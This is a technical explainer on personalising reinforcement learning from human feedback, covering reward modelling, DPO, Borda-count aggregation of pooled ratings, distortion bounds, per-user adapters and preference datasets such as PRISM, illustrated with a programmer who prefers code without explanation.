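# Personalising reinforcement learning from human feedback to individual users' preferences and corrections

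## How a model is trained on many people's ratings

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgements of its answers. People compare two answers to the same request and pick the better one. A second model learns to predict those picks, and the language model then learns to write answers that the second model scores highly. OpenAI used the method to build ChatGPT, and other large developers have used it extensively since. A personalised assistant should instead answer each user the way that user wants and take in their corrections along the way, even where most people would want a different answer.

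RLHF is now one part of a longer process called post-training. In his textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2025) places it alongside instruction tuning, in which the model imitates good answers, and reinforcement learning on tasks whose results a program can check, such as mathematics. RLHF is used for qualities that a program can't check, mainly style and preferences that are hard to write as rules, such as whether a piece of code should come with an explanation.

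### From a pretrained model to a reward model

The process starts from a pretrained model, which has learned from a very large body of text to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word). It continues text but does not reliably answer questions. Lambert gave the base version of Llama 3.1 405B the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was". It completed the sentence with George W. Bush, then continued with stray web text, including mentions of the governor of Florida and an executive order. Tülu 3 405B, a model with full post-training, named Bush, gave his dates in office and stopped.

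Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, described the method that later systems built on. Their team at OpenAI started from the pretrained model GPT-3 and called the result InstructGPT. They first trained GPT-3 to imitate answers that people had written, using about 13,000 prompts. They then collected preference comparisons, in which a person chooses the better of two responses to the same prompt. About 40 contractors compared responses to some 33,000 prompts. To save time, each contractor ranked four to nine responses at once, which yielded between 6 and 36 comparisons per ranking.

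A comparison contains very little information. As Lambert points out, the chosen response need not be correct, only better than the one beside it. Some interfaces let people record how strongly they prefer a response, but developers have commonly reduced this to a win or loss before training. The data also leaves out the reason for the choice. Because labels cost money, most InstructGPT comparisons received a label from only one contractor. When Ouyang and colleagues measured agreement, their contractors agreed with one another about 73% of the time. The disagreements must reflect some mixture of carelessness and real differences in taste, which one label per comparison cannot separate.

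The comparisons serve to train a reward model, which takes a prompt and a response and returns a single number, the score. Developers usually make one from the instruction-tuned language model by replacing its last layer, which predicts words, with a layer that puts out one number. The link between scores and choices is the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from the statistics of paired comparisons:

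P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = σ( r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂) )

Here x is the prompt, y₁ and y₂ are the two responses, and r is the score. The sigmoid function, σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)), turns any number into a probability. Equal scores give 50%, a lead of 2.2 points gives 90%, and a lead of 4.6 gives 99%. Only the difference between the scores matters, so adding ten points to every score would leave the probabilities unchanged.

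Training adjusts the reward model until its probabilities fit the recorded choices. If y₁ is the response that the person chose, the loss for that comparison is

loss = −log σ( r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂) )

and training lowers the average of this quantity over all comparisons. A reward model that gave the chosen response a 90% chance incurs a loss of about 0.1. If it gave that response a 10% chance, the loss is about 2.3, so confident mistakes weigh most. When developers train on everyone's comparisons together, without telling the model who made which, the result is a pooled reward model. This is the usual practice.

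### Training the policy against the scores

In the last stage, the language model, called the policy, writes a response to a prompt. The reward model scores the response, and a reinforcement learning algorithm changes the policy's weights so that high-scoring responses become more likely. Ouyang and colleagues used about 31,000 further prompts for this stage and needed no new human labels, because the reward model, rather than the contractors, scored the responses.

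A stand-in has limits. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, explain that a reward model is accurate only on text similar to what it was trained on, and that a policy free to chase the score may also collapse onto a few high-scoring answers. Developers therefore subtract a penalty for moving away from the starting point:

maximise E[ r(x, y) ] − β · KL( π(y | x) ‖ π_ref(y | x) )

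In this objective, π(y | x) is the probability that the policy writes response y to prompt x, and π_ref is the reference policy, normally the instruction-tuned model from which training began. E is the average over prompts and the policy's responses to them. KL, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how much two probability distributions differ, and is zero when they are identical. The developer sets β, and a larger value keeps the policy closer to the reference but leaves it less room to raise its score.

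This problem has an exact solution:

π(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) · exp( r(x, y) / β ) / Z(x)

The term Z(x) only makes the probabilities add up to one, so the policy is proportional to the reference policy times exp(r/β). When β is small, a majority preference among raters can become a near-certainty in what the model writes. Suppose the reference policy writes two responses equally often and nine raters in ten prefer the first. A well-fitted reward model then scores the first response 2.2 points higher. With β = 1, the trained policy writes the preferred response nine times as often as the other. With β = 0.5 the odds are 81 to 1, and with β = 0.1 they exceed three billion to one.

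Nobody can compute Z(x) directly for a language model, because it sums over every possible response. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), the method that Rafailov and colleagues introduced, avoids the difficulty. They rearranged the solution so that it expresses the score through the policy: r(x, y) = β log( π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x) ) + β log Z(x). The Bradley-Terry formula uses only the difference between two scores for the same prompt, and in that difference Z(x) cancels. With y₁ again the chosen response, what remains is a loss on the policy itself:

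loss = −log σ( β log[ π(y₁ | x) / π_ref(y₁ | x) ] − β log[ π(y₂ | x) / π_ref(y₂ | x) ] )

DPO trains the policy directly on the comparisons, without a separate reward model or a reinforcement learning loop. Each update makes the chosen response more likely relative to the rejected one, with the largest changes where the policy currently ranks the two in the wrong order. Lambert reports that DPO performed slightly worse than reinforcement learning with a reward model in several studies, but developers still use it widely because it is simple. He thinks the choice of data matters far more than the choice of algorithm.

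### What is missing, and what pooling does well

These formulas include a prompt, a response, a score and a policy, but no symbol for the user. If two people judge the same pair in opposite ways, the data contain two records with y₁ and y₂ swapped, and training treats their disagreement as it would treat one person's inconsistency. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, call the rater's identity "hidden context", meaning information that affects the ratings but is not an input to the reward model. They prove that training then combines the raters by a voting rule, the Borda count. Barreto, Dumoulin and colleagues (2025), in *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features*, say the usual practice amounts to assuming a single user whose preferences are the average of the population's.

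Ouyang and colleagues acknowledged that their model reflected the average preferences of a specific group of people. Their contractors were mostly English speakers in the United States and Southeast Asia, who followed instructions from OpenAI's researchers and judged answers to other people's prompts. The team wrote that no one can train a system to match everyone's preferences at once, and suggested models that take the preferences of particular groups as an input.

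An individual user's preferences can reach the model only through the prompt x. If a request contains the words "code only", the reward model can score a bare block of code above an annotated one, and the policy can learn to comply. InstructGPT followed explicit constraints in a prompt more often than GPT-3. So an assistant trained on pooled ratings can serve a user with unusual preferences if the user repeats them in every prompt. A preference stated in an earlier conversation has no effect unless another part of the system puts it back into the prompt or stores it elsewhere.

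Pooling also has merits. A contractor who is tired or misreads a prompt makes an error that has little to do with anyone else's, and over tens of thousands of comparisons such errors largely cancel, leaving the preferences that many people share. Ouyang and colleagues split their contractors into five groups, trained reward models on four and tested them on the fifth. The models predicted 69.6% of the choices of people in the held-out group, against 72.4% for people in the training data. Contractors preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of GPT-3 with 175 billion, and a separate set of contractors whose ratings were not used in training favoured InstructGPT at about the same rate. On tasks where the answer should use only information in the prompt, InstructGPT invented material in 21% of cases and GPT-3 in 41%. The improvement on toxicity was smaller,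 with InstructGPT producing about 25% fewer toxic outputs when the prompt asked for respect and showing no advantage when it did not. The separate contractors came from the same vendors as the first group, so the test shows agreement among similar paid workers but not how far users at large would agree.

Barreto and colleagues give a theoretical reason to keep pooling people's ratings where they agree. A model that can tell users apart has more to learn, so if everyone wants the same thing, it may need more examples to match the accuracy of a pooled model. A user gains little from having her own reward model to judge whether a program runs or a medical claim is false.

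### What Ana can give, and where an assistant can keep it

Suppose that Ana, a programmer, wants her assistant to give her code without explanation, but 90% of the people whose ratings trained it prefer code with explanation. Neither preference is wrong, and more training on the same people's ratings would not bring the assistant closer to what she wants.

The least detailed feedback Ana can give is a rating. She may pick the shorter of two drafts, a preference comparison that the existing pipeline can already use. She may also click a thumbs-down under a single answer, which gives the developer no second response to compare it with; Lambert mentions algorithms designed for such one-sided labels. Neither rating records her reason, so the developer can't tell whether a thumbs-down concerns the explanation, the variable names or a bug.

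Ana can also correct an answer in words. If she writes that this function must return a list instead of printing it, she gives far more information than a click could, but her remark applies only to that answer. If she writes that from now on she wants only the code, she makes a persistent correction, which she means to apply to later conversations too. The wording does not always show which kind she intends. "Skip the explanation" could mean that she is in a hurry today or that she never wants explanations. Even a persistent correction may stop being true, since the RLHF Book's *Lecture 8*, a companion to Lambert's textbook, lists drift over time and dependence on context among the known properties of human preferences. If the assistant keeps every remark, it will apply some where Ana does not want them, but if it keeps none, she will have to repeat herself.

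An assistant can keep Ana's correction in five places. The simplest is the current conversation, which the model reads before each reply. Another is a per-user memory, which is text about Ana that the system stores outside the model's weights and adds to the model's input when needed. Memory systems differ in what they store and when they retrieve it, but none of them changes the model.

A user vector is a short list of numbers that represents one user's preferences inside a model. In Barreto and colleagues' design, the reward model learns general features of responses from everybody's comparisons, and each person's score for a response is a weighted sum of those features. The weights are that person's user vector. To adapt to a new person, the system freezes the features and fits only the weights, and a few of that person's comparisons can be enough to do this. Ana's vector might put a negative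 weight on a feature that tracks explanatory prose.

An adapter is a small set of extra weights that changes the behaviour of a shared model and that an operator can swap for another. The usual kind is LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation, which Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, introduced. A language model consists largely of big tables of numbers, or matrices. LoRA leaves each original matrix W₀ untouched and adds to it the product of two thin ones:

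W = W₀ + BA

If W₀ is a d × k matrix, then B is d × r and A is r × k, where the rank r (not the score from the earlier formulas) is far smaller than d or k. A 12,288 × 12,288 matrix, the size found in GPT-3, holds about 151 million numbers, whereas B and A with a rank of 4 hold under 100,000 between them. B starts at zero, so a new adapter changes nothing until training begins. For GPT-3, Hu and colleagues cut the file that each adapted version needs from 350 gigabytes to 35 megabytes. A hundred of these files plus the shared base model take about 354 gigabytes, whereas a hundred full copies would take 35 terabytes.

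Those savings make it possible to consider an adapter for each user. Merging Ana's adapter into the shared matrices makes it awkward to process her request in the same batch as someone else's. *S-LoRA* (2023) presents a system for serving thousands of adapters concurrently. Small adapters may also be sufficient. According to Thinking Machines' *lora primer*, LoRA performs as well as full retraining in reinforcement learning even at small ranks.

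The fifth place is the shared weights, the parameters that produce the answers for everyone.

| Where the correction is kept | Who is affected | How long it lasts |
|---|---|---|
| Current conversation | Ana | Until the conversation ends or her words drop out of the model's input |
| Per-user memory | Ana | Until she or the system edits or deletes the text; it can outlive a change of model |
| User vector | Ana | Until the system refits it; a new model with different features needs a new vector |
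| Per-user adapter | Ana | As long as the shared model for which it was trained stays in use |
| Shared weights | Every user | Until later training overrides it; nobody can simply delete it |

Standard RLHF changes only the shared weights. If the next round of training includes Ana's choice of the shorter draft along with everyone else's comparisons, any change it makes to the model also affects people who like their code explained.

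## Why a pooled reward model loses one user's corrections

Suppose a developer has 100,000 preference comparisons between code with an explanation and code alone, and raters preferred the version with an explanation in 90,000 of them. A pooled reward model fits these choices best when it scores that version ln(90,000 / 10,000) = ln 9 ≈ 2.197 points higher. Ana then corrects her assistant fifty times, and the developer adds each correction to the data as a preference for code alone. The best-fitting difference in scores falls to ln(90,000 / 10,050) ≈ 2.192.

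With β = 0.5 and a reference policy that explains its code half the time, optimisation turns the 90% majority into a policy that explains its code 98.78% of the time without Ana's corrections and 98.77% with them, a difference she would not notice.

To cancel the lead, the developer would need 80,000 corrections, which is fifty each from 1,600 users like Ana. Counting each of Ana's fifty corrections 1,600 times would have the same effect. Ana would then still get explanations half the time, and the 90% of users who want them would lose half of theirs. The pooled model gives a response the same score for every user, so giving Ana's corrections more weight makes the results worse for users who want explanations.

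This arithmetic treats all requests for code as a single prompt. A real reward model also takes the request as input, so it may learn to favour bare code for some unusual prompts. But for an ordinary request that thousands of people send, Ana's corrections are still fifty among 100,000.

### The ranking that pooled training produces

With only two responses, the pooled reward model follows the majority. With more, it follows the Borda count, as Siththaranjan and colleagues proved. Their "hidden context" covers more than the rater's identity. It can also be a passing mood, a fact that only the rater can see, or an instruction to judge by one standard when other raters have a different one. Write z for the hidden context and p(a, b) for the share of comparisons in which response a beats response b, averaged over every z in the data. The Borda count of a response is its average win rate against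 all n responses, counting a tie with itself:

BC(a) = (1/n) Σ_b p(a, b)

By the theorem, the best-fitting scores rank the responses in the same order as their Borda counts if data is unlimited, every pair is compared equally often, and the reward model can assign any score.

The proof starts from the fact that, at the best fit, no small change to any one score can lower the loss. Setting the derivative to zero gives, for each response a,

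Σ_{c≠a} σ( r(a) − r(c) ) = Σ_{c≠a} p(a, c)

The left side is the number of wins the model predicts for a, and the right side is the number a actually has in the data. Suppose a has a higher Borda count than b but no higher score. Then the model predicts at most as many wins for a as for b against any third response, and it gives a at most an even chance against b. So a's predicted total is no larger than b's. But predicted totals equal actual totals, and a has more actual wins than b, which is a contradiction.

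DPO has the same problem, even though it skips the reward model. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues, 2025) showed that DPO also raises and lowers the probabilities of responses in Borda order. In its example, three types of reader are equally common. The first values a long summary at 4, a medium one at 1 and a short one at 0. The second values short at 4, medium at 1 and long at 0. The third values medium at 1 and the others at 0. Short and long summaries each have an average value of 1.33 and medium ones an average of 1, yet the medium summary ranks first because it wins 50.3% of its comparisons with each of the others. Pooled training could settle on lightly commented code in the same way, although few users strongly want it.

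The order can also depend on which responses the developer chose to compare. Shirali and colleagues took 1,519 questions from Pew opinion surveys and estimated how much each group of respondents valued each answer. For 306 of them, changing how often each answer appeared in comparisons could alter the Borda ranking, and for 136 it could change which answer ranked first. Collecting more comparisons of the same kind would not remove the effect.

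Borda count also gives raters a reason to answer dishonestly. Suppose three of five raters prefer code with short comments, then bare code, then a full explanation. Ana and one ally rank bare code first, short comments second and the full explanation last. If all five judge every pair honestly, short comments win eight comparisons and bare code wins seven. If Ana and her ally falsely choose the full explanation over short comments, short comments drop to six wins and bare code comes first. One user has little power to do this among 100,000 comparisons, but an organised group has more, and so does anyone whose feedback the developer weights heavily. These false answers would also introduce errors into any later model of Ana's own preferences.

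### Weak majorities and strong minorities

Neither majority voting nor Borda count measures how strongly people prefer one response to another. Suppose 60% of users value response A at 1 and response B at 0, and the other 40% value A at 0 and B at 10. The average value, or expected utility, is 0.6 for A and 4 for B. If people always choose the response they value more, A wins 60% of comparisons and the pooled reward model ranks it first.

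The result changes if each person chooses with some randomness, following their own Bradley-Terry formula. Members of the majority, who care little, then pick A only 73% of the time, while the minority almost always pick B, so B wins 56% of comparisons. Noisy choices therefore carry some information about how strongly people prefer an option. But the sigmoid flattens quickly, so B would still win 56% if the minority valued it at 1,000 instead of 10.

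Siththaranjan and colleagues illustrate the danger with a college-admissions chatbot whose users are mostly well off. Most of them prefer answers that leave out the Pell Grant, a form of aid for low-income students, so pooled training teaches the chatbot to mention it less. This helps the majority slightly but greatly harms the students who need the grant. The same work also finds that pooling is sound if the hidden context adds the same kind of random noise to the value of every response, because the pooled ranking then matches the ranking by expected utility. Careless clicking may come close to meeting this condition, but a stable dislike of explanations does not, because it lowers the value of some responses and not others.

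Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, calculated how bad the loss can get. They define the distortion of a training method as the best average utility any permitted policy could achieve, divided by the average utility of the policy that the method produces, in the worst case over all populations. A distortion of 2 means that users may receive half the benefit they could have had. Utilities run from 0 to 1, and a number s measures how reliably each person's choices follow their utilities. If each user supplies one comparison and there are many possible responses, no method can guarantee a distortion below

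(s/2) · (1 + e^(−s)) / (1 − e^(−s))

even with unlimited users. At s = 5 the limit is about 2.5. The proof imagines a small minority that gains a great deal from one special response and a majority that gains very little from each of the others. Gölz and colleagues choose the sizes of the two groups so that every response wins exactly half its comparisons, which leaves no trace in the data of which one is special.

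RLHF and DPO can do worse than this limit. When s is large, their distortion can be about twice as high, and it can grow exponentially with s if the developer penalises moving away from the reference policy. The exponential growth arises when most comparisons involve a response that the reference policy almost never produces. The scores of the other responses then reflect how each fared against that one, and may rank them in the wrong order. Nash learning from human feedback reaches the limit exactly by looking for a policy that no other permitted policy would beat on average in pairwise comparisons. *The Sign Estimator* also finds that standard training gives weak preferences too much influence and strong ones too little. The distortion figures describe the worst possible population, so they do not measure how much real users lose.

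Even a method with no distortion would probably fail Ana. If everyone cares equally about getting their preferred version, explained code has an average utility of 0.9 and bare code 0.1. Bare code would average higher only if Ana's minority cared more than nine times as much as everyone else.

### Choosing after the user is known

Barreto and colleagues use an example to argue for treating users separately. Suppose 51% of people prefer one answer to a subjective question and 49% prefer another. An assistant that always gives the first answer disappoints 49% of people every time. If it gives the first answer 51% of the time and the second 49% of the time, it disappoints everyone about half the time.

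For a particular user, let z now be the probability that this person prefers the first of two responses. An assistant that has to choose before it knows who is asking will satisfy users at most max(E[z], 1 − E[z]) of the time, where E is the average over users. If it can choose afterwards, it can give each person the response that they are more likely to want, and

E[ max(z, 1 − z) ] ≥ max( E[z], 1 − E[z] )

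The inequality holds because, for every user, the larger of z and 1 − z is at least as big as either one. If nine users in ten always want explanations and the rest never do, knowing the user raises satisfaction from 90% to 100%. In the 51/49 case, satisfaction rises from 51% to 100% if each user always makes the same choice. But if every user would choose the explanation nine times in ten, both sides of the inequality equal 0.9 and knowing the user adds nothing.

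The guarantee assumes that the assistant knows z, and a poor estimate can do harm. Suppose every user has z = 0.9 and the assistant judges each by a single comparison. It will give bare code to the 10% of users who happened to pick it in that comparison. It then satisfies users 82% of the time, compared with 90% if it had ignored the comparisons.

Knowing which groups a user belongs to is useful to the extent that members of each group share preferences. Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, proved that if the available information about users is unrelated to their preferences, no algorithm can guarantee any group a better result than the limit found by Gölz and colleagues allows. If nearly all members of a group share a favourite response, and the policy is allowed to produce it, their method brings that group's distortion close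 to 1 as data accumulate. They tested it on people's ratings of four coffees, using one simulated comparison per person. Distortion in the worst-served group averaged 1.08, compared with 1.28 for Nash learning, which treated everyone alike. Knowing that Ana is a programmer would help her if most programmers want bare code, but otherwise it might not.

### Telling a divided population from a noisy one

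The value of personalisation depends on whether the 10% of choices that favoured bare code came from people like Ana or from everybody's occasional whims. We can't tell which from a dataset with only one two-way choice from each anonymous rater.

*Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity* (Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis, 2025) gives a short proof. Suppose half of all users weigh the features of a response in one way and the other half weigh them in exactly the opposite way. Any advantage a response has with the first half is an equal disadvantage with the second, so users split 50/50 on every pair of responses. The data look the same as if everyone had chosen at random, and recruiting more raters does not help.

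A third possibility is that some raters have no preference and pick one only because the form requires it. Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026), in *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, worked out exactly which mixtures of firm disagreement, noise and indifference fit a given split. For the 90/10 split, three of them are:

| Population | Two different raters disagree | One rater, asked twice, disagrees with herself |
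|---|---|---|
| 90% always choose the explanation and 10% always choose bare code | 18% | 0% |
| Everyone chooses the explanation nine times in ten | 18% | 18% |
| 80% always choose the explanation and 20% have no preference and pick at random | 18% | 10% |

Anonymous single choices give us only the middle column, which is the same in every row. In the first population a tenth of users share Ana's preference, and in the others nobody does. Asking the same person again distinguishes the three populations. Saravanan and colleagues prove that the rate at which two people disagree, minus the rate at which one person's two answers disagree, is exactly half the variance in raters' average answers, with the choices coded as +1 and −1. The result assumes that a person's second answer depends on her taste and not on her memory of the first. Raters who try to look consistent would make the population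 seem more divided than it is.

A "no preference" button lets raters report indifference directly. In simulations, Saravanan and colleagues had to decide for each question whether to average out noise, personalise, or ask the user. They used 512 anonymous choices per question, with up to 64 repeated judgements and 64 judgements that allowed abstention. Only all three kinds of data together reliably led to the right decision. The simulated raters behaved exactly as the theory assumes, but real raters may not.

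Chidambaram and colleagues propose asking each rater to pick the best of three responses. They apply an earlier econometrics theorem showing that such choices reveal the mix of preferences in a population if each person's score is a weighted sum of known features, the responses vary enough, and what raters see does not depend on their tastes. In a test with three artificial personalities, two of them exact opposites, three-way choices raised accuracy for the opposite pair from 51.5% and 55.0% to 58.4% each. Accuracy for the third personality fell slightly, from 65.1% to 63.4%. Models trained with the personality labels reached 71% to 77%, so three-way choices recovered only part of the accuracy that the labels provide.

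A system can also learn the mix of preferences in a population without learning Ana's. It could learn from strangers' three-way choices that a tenth of users want bare code, but it needs information from Ana herself to know that she is one of them. Chidambaram and colleagues show that a system can work out one person's preferences from enough varied two-way comparisons by that person, although the number required grows with the number of features in the reward model.

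Even a little information about who gave which rating is useful. Shirali and colleagues proved that no method can learn the average reward across user types from anonymous comparisons, then derived a partial correction to DPO that needs only pairs of judgements from the same person. Barreto and colleagues ask for a non-identifying rater number on each comparison. Developers already have this information when they collect the data and need only keep it. They still have to measure how much real raters differ, and a user-conditioned reward model, which takes a representation of the user as input, can then use those differences.

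### Modelling the spread of opinion

Siththaranjan and colleagues proposed a remedy that needs no rater numbers. In distributional preference learning, the reward model returns a range of possible scores for each response. One version outputs a mean μ and a standard deviation, which measures the spread. If s_a and s_b are the standard deviations for responses a and b, the loss for a comparison that a wins is

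loss = −log Φ( (μ_a − μ_b) / √(s_a² + s_b²) )

where Φ(t) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below t. A second version divides the range into ten possible scores and gives each a probability.

They tested both on data in which the judge chose the more helpful response in half of the comparisons and the less harmful one in the other half, with no label showing which standard applied. In the mean-and-spread version, the response itself accounted for 89% of the variation in scores when the data contained only helpfulness judgements, 77% with only harmlessness judgements, and 53% with the mixture. The lower percentage for the mixture was a sign that the reward model's inputs lacked information that affected the judgements.

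The spread can also make a reward model more cautious. Siththaranjan and colleagues collected 187 pairs of answers to jailbreak prompts, which try to trick a chatbot into giving harmful answers. An ordinary reward model trained on the mixed data scored the harmful answer higher in 25% of pairs. The ten-score version did so in 13% when it rated each answer by the bottom 1% of its range. Its accuracy on helpfulness was then 66%, against 68% for the ordinary model. Without the bottom-1% rule, the ten-score version scored the harmful answer higher in 32% of pairs, so the improvement came from using the spread to penalise disputed answers.

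The method may reveal that scores for explained code vary widely, which would be a good reason to investigate. But it can't tell the assistant that Ana is at one end of the range, because the range is the same whoever is asking. A cautious policy might choose an answer that few people hate, such as lightly commented code. The spread also can't distinguish lasting differences in taste from noise, since the method counts both as hidden context. Even the size of the spread is uncertain for a single pair of responses, because a lead of 1.28 with a combined spread of 1 predicts the same 90/10 split as a lead of 12.8 with a combined spread of 10. Only the pattern across many responses can narrow it down.

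### Inferring the user from the prompt

A defender of pooling can object that a large enough model doesn't need the user's identity as an input, because how people write reveals a lot about them. For example, someone who pastes in a tightly written module and asks for "the iterator version" probably doesn't need an explanation of iterators. A pooled reward model can learn the average preference of people who send a particular kind of prompt, and a more capable model can use subtler cues. If two-thirds of people who write terse, technical requests want only code, the model can learn to score code-only responses higher for those requests.

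Siththaranjan and colleagues encountered this effect when preparing their jailbreak experiment. In the original data, raters had mostly judged ordinary requests for helpfulness and provocative ones for harmlessness, so the reward model could infer the standard from the prompt. To make the standard a hidden context, the team had GPT-3.5 relabel half of the data by the opposite standard.

Inferring a user's preference from the prompt works when the two are correlated, but it still gives Ana the average preference of people who write as she does. If two-thirds of them want bare code, the other third will get it too, and the majority will outweigh their corrections, as it did hers. Ana may also write differently when she asks about a language she is learning, so an assistant that takes her for an expert on Monday may take her for a beginner on Tuesday.

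A persistent correction is even harder to infer. On Monday Ana writes that from now on she wants only the code. On Tuesday she opens a new conversation and asks for a function that parses dates, in the same words thousands of others have used. A policy maps a prompt to probabilities over responses, so identical prompts get the same probabilities, whatever the size of the model. If 90% of the people who send this prompt want an explanation, even a perfect pooled reward model has an average loss of 0.325 on their choices, because nothing in its input distinguishes Ana from the others.

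Brodkey and colleagues point out that assistants with user accounts already have access to custom instructions, settings and stored memories. A stored copy of Monday's correction could distinguish Ana's request from the others, provided the system recognises that the correction applies to a request about dates.

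## Measuring how far users differ and collecting ratings that show it

Before personalising an assistant, a developer needs to know how much of the disagreement among users is lasting. The InstructGPT contractors disagreed on about 27% of comparisons. If each contractor would also have reversed 27% of their own choices when asked again, none of that disagreement reflects lasting differences, and a pooled reward model would do as well as a personalised one. If each would have reversed only 7%, the other 20 points come from lasting differences, which a model can learn. *Beyond Consensus* (2026), a survey of research on annotator disagreement, separates systematic from random variation for the same reason.

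### Inconsistency and the ceiling it sets

Let z again be the probability that a particular person prefers the first of two responses. The result that Saravanan and colleagues proved then becomes

(rate at which two people disagree) − (rate at which one person reverses herself) = 2 · Var(z)

where Var(z) is the variance of z across people. A gap of 20 points means a variance of 0.1, or a standard deviation of about 0.32, which is a large spread for a probability.

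A person's inconsistency also limits how accurately any model can predict her choices. If she makes the same choice both times on a share c of repeated pairs, the highest achievable accuracy is between c and (1 + √(2c − 1)) / 2. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) reports c = 0.68 for ten people who repeated 75 comparisons after three days, which puts the limit between 68% and 80%. The limit is 80% if she picks her favourite four times in five on every pair, and 68% if she is certain about 36% of pairs and picks at random on the rest. Personalisation can raise accuracy above a pooled model's only up to this limit.

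*PRISM-X* (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, 2026) estimated a similar ceiling from people who both scored and ranked their conversations with four models. Participants ranked their highest-scored conversation first 68.8% of the time, compared with 25% by chance. They gave both judgements in one sitting, so the figure doesn't measure whether their preferences last.

Some inconsistency arises because people have no preference to report. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, searched PRISM, a 2024 dataset of chatbot ratings, for people who had rated the same response to the same prompt more than once. They examined 44 cases in which the scores were at least 15 points apart on a 100-point scale. One person scored the same routine reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100. Another scored the same neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model at 87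 and then 54. Ghafouri and colleagues classed 25 cases as non-attitudes, meaning answers from people with no real opinion, and 14 as preferences formed on the spot. They selected the cases because the scores differed, so these counts do not show how common inconsistency is.

Their analysis of PluriHarms, in which people rate how harmful prompts are, is a better guide to how common it is. For three pairs of prompts with the same meaning but different wording, 71% of people's paired scores were within 15 points of each other and 17% were more than 30 points apart. Dropping inconsistent raters can also shift the overall results. The more consistent half of the raters scored prompts about 13 points more harmful on average, and removing the most inconsistent people reversed the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts. We don't yet know whether such filtering improves a reward model, so it seems safer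 to keep the inconsistent raters' scores and use repeated items to estimate the noise.

People also use rating scales differently, which can look like a difference in taste. *PEBS* (Raj, 2026) gave each of 1,394 PRISM raters a personal correction for how generously they scored and how widely their scores were spread. This reduced the error in predicting their scores by 8.6%, but accuracy in predicting their choices stayed at 68.3%, because someone who adds ten points to everything still prefers the same response. Developers should therefore measure disagreement using choices or rankings rather than raw scores.

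### Datasets that keep the rater's identity

In 2024 a team led by Hannah Rose Kirk of the University of Oxford released PRISM, a dataset that links ratings to the people who gave them. Its 1,500 participants came from 75 countries, but the sample leans towards white, Western and English-speaking people. Each participant described how they wanted an AI system to behave. They then wrote prompts, some on any subject they liked and some on values or controversies, and scored up to four responses from different models on a slider. The conversation continued with the model they had scored highest. The dataset contains 8,011 conversations and 68,371 ratings of responses from 21 models.

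Two years later, Kirk and colleagues brought back 530 of these people. Shown their original descriptions, 92% agreed that they still reflected their preferences. This is encouraging, but people may readily endorse a statement they know they wrote, and their choices may change even if their descriptions don't.

The participants then compared four models without knowing which was which. Two had received further training on PRISM, one on everyone's pooled choices and the other with a user vector for each person. When shown one response from each model, participants chose the user-vector model in 31.8% of trials, the pooled model in 28.5%, a generic model in 22.0%, and a model prompted with a written description of the user in 17.7%. After longer conversations, they scored the user-vector model only 1.5 points out of 100 above the pooled model. Most of the benefit therefore came from training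 on a varied population.

This small gap does not show that people hardly differ, because PRISM has little information about each person. The median participant supplied 19 comparisons. The researchers also told the models to keep responses under 50 words so that length would not sway the ratings. The data can therefore reveal little about how much detail each person likes.

Meta's Community Alignment dataset has more data per person. For *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025), Zhang, Milli and colleagues hired 3,603 annotators in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Each annotator chose the best of four responses, both to prompts that many others saw and to prompts of their own. The table compares the dataset with PRISM and with HH-RLHF, an older Anthropic dataset of judgements about helpfulness and harm.

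| | HH-RLHF | PRISM | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparisons | 169,352 | 27,172 | 233,319 |
| Raters | 115 | 1,500 | 3,603 |
| Links comparisons to raters | No | Yes | Yes |
| Median comparisons per rater | Unknown | 19 | 67 |
| Raters per prompt | 1 | 1 | At least 10 for 2,582 prompts |
| Comparisons not in English | 0% | 1% | 66% |
| Written reasons | None | Per conversation | For 44% of comparisons |

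Zhang and colleagues also changed how they produced the responses, asking a model in a single prompt for four "that represent diverse values". They had first surveyed 15,000 people in the same five countries, offering responses chosen to express different values, such as religious tradition or secular reasoning. People's choices varied widely within every country, but the usual English responses of 21 language models matched the values of only 41% of people. When a model wrote four responses independently, on average only 15% of the sets included one with traditional values. The single prompt raised this to 60%.

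Ratings can reveal a preference only if the responses differ in the feature the rater cares about. If every response explains its code, Ana's choices can't show that she wants code without explanations. Zhang and colleagues tested how this affects training by having GPT-4o choose responses according to one set of values at a time. Models fine-tuned on choices between independently written responses beat the original model at expressing those values only about as often as chance, while those fine-tuned on deliberately varied responses won about 70% to 90% of the time.

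### Which preferences vary most

Length and format are frequent causes of disagreement. *Diverging Preferences* (2024) sorted disagreements from two datasets by hand and found four main causes: ambiguous prompts, level of detail, layout, and refusals. Raters as a group lean towards longer answers. In the PRISM follow-up, each additional 100 characters in a first response multiplied the odds that a participant would choose it by 1.57. But individuals often disagreed about how much detail they wanted, as Ana does with most raters. Users also differ on tone. Shen, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Persona Learning from Feedback for Personalized AI Assistants*, took warm versus impersonal and concise versus thorough as the common differences in what PRISM users asked for.

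Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026), in *What's In My Human Feedback?*, measured how much each preference varies between people in Community Alignment. They used software to find recurring differences between responses, such as bullet points or optimism, and fitted this model to each one:

P(rater a prefers the first response) = σ( α + b_a · f + γ · ℓ ), with b_a ~ Normal(b, τ²)

Here f is how much more of the feature the first response has, ℓ is the difference in length, and α and γ are fitted constants. The coefficient b_a is how much rater a likes the feature. It has mean b and standard deviation τ across raters, so a large τ means raters differ widely.

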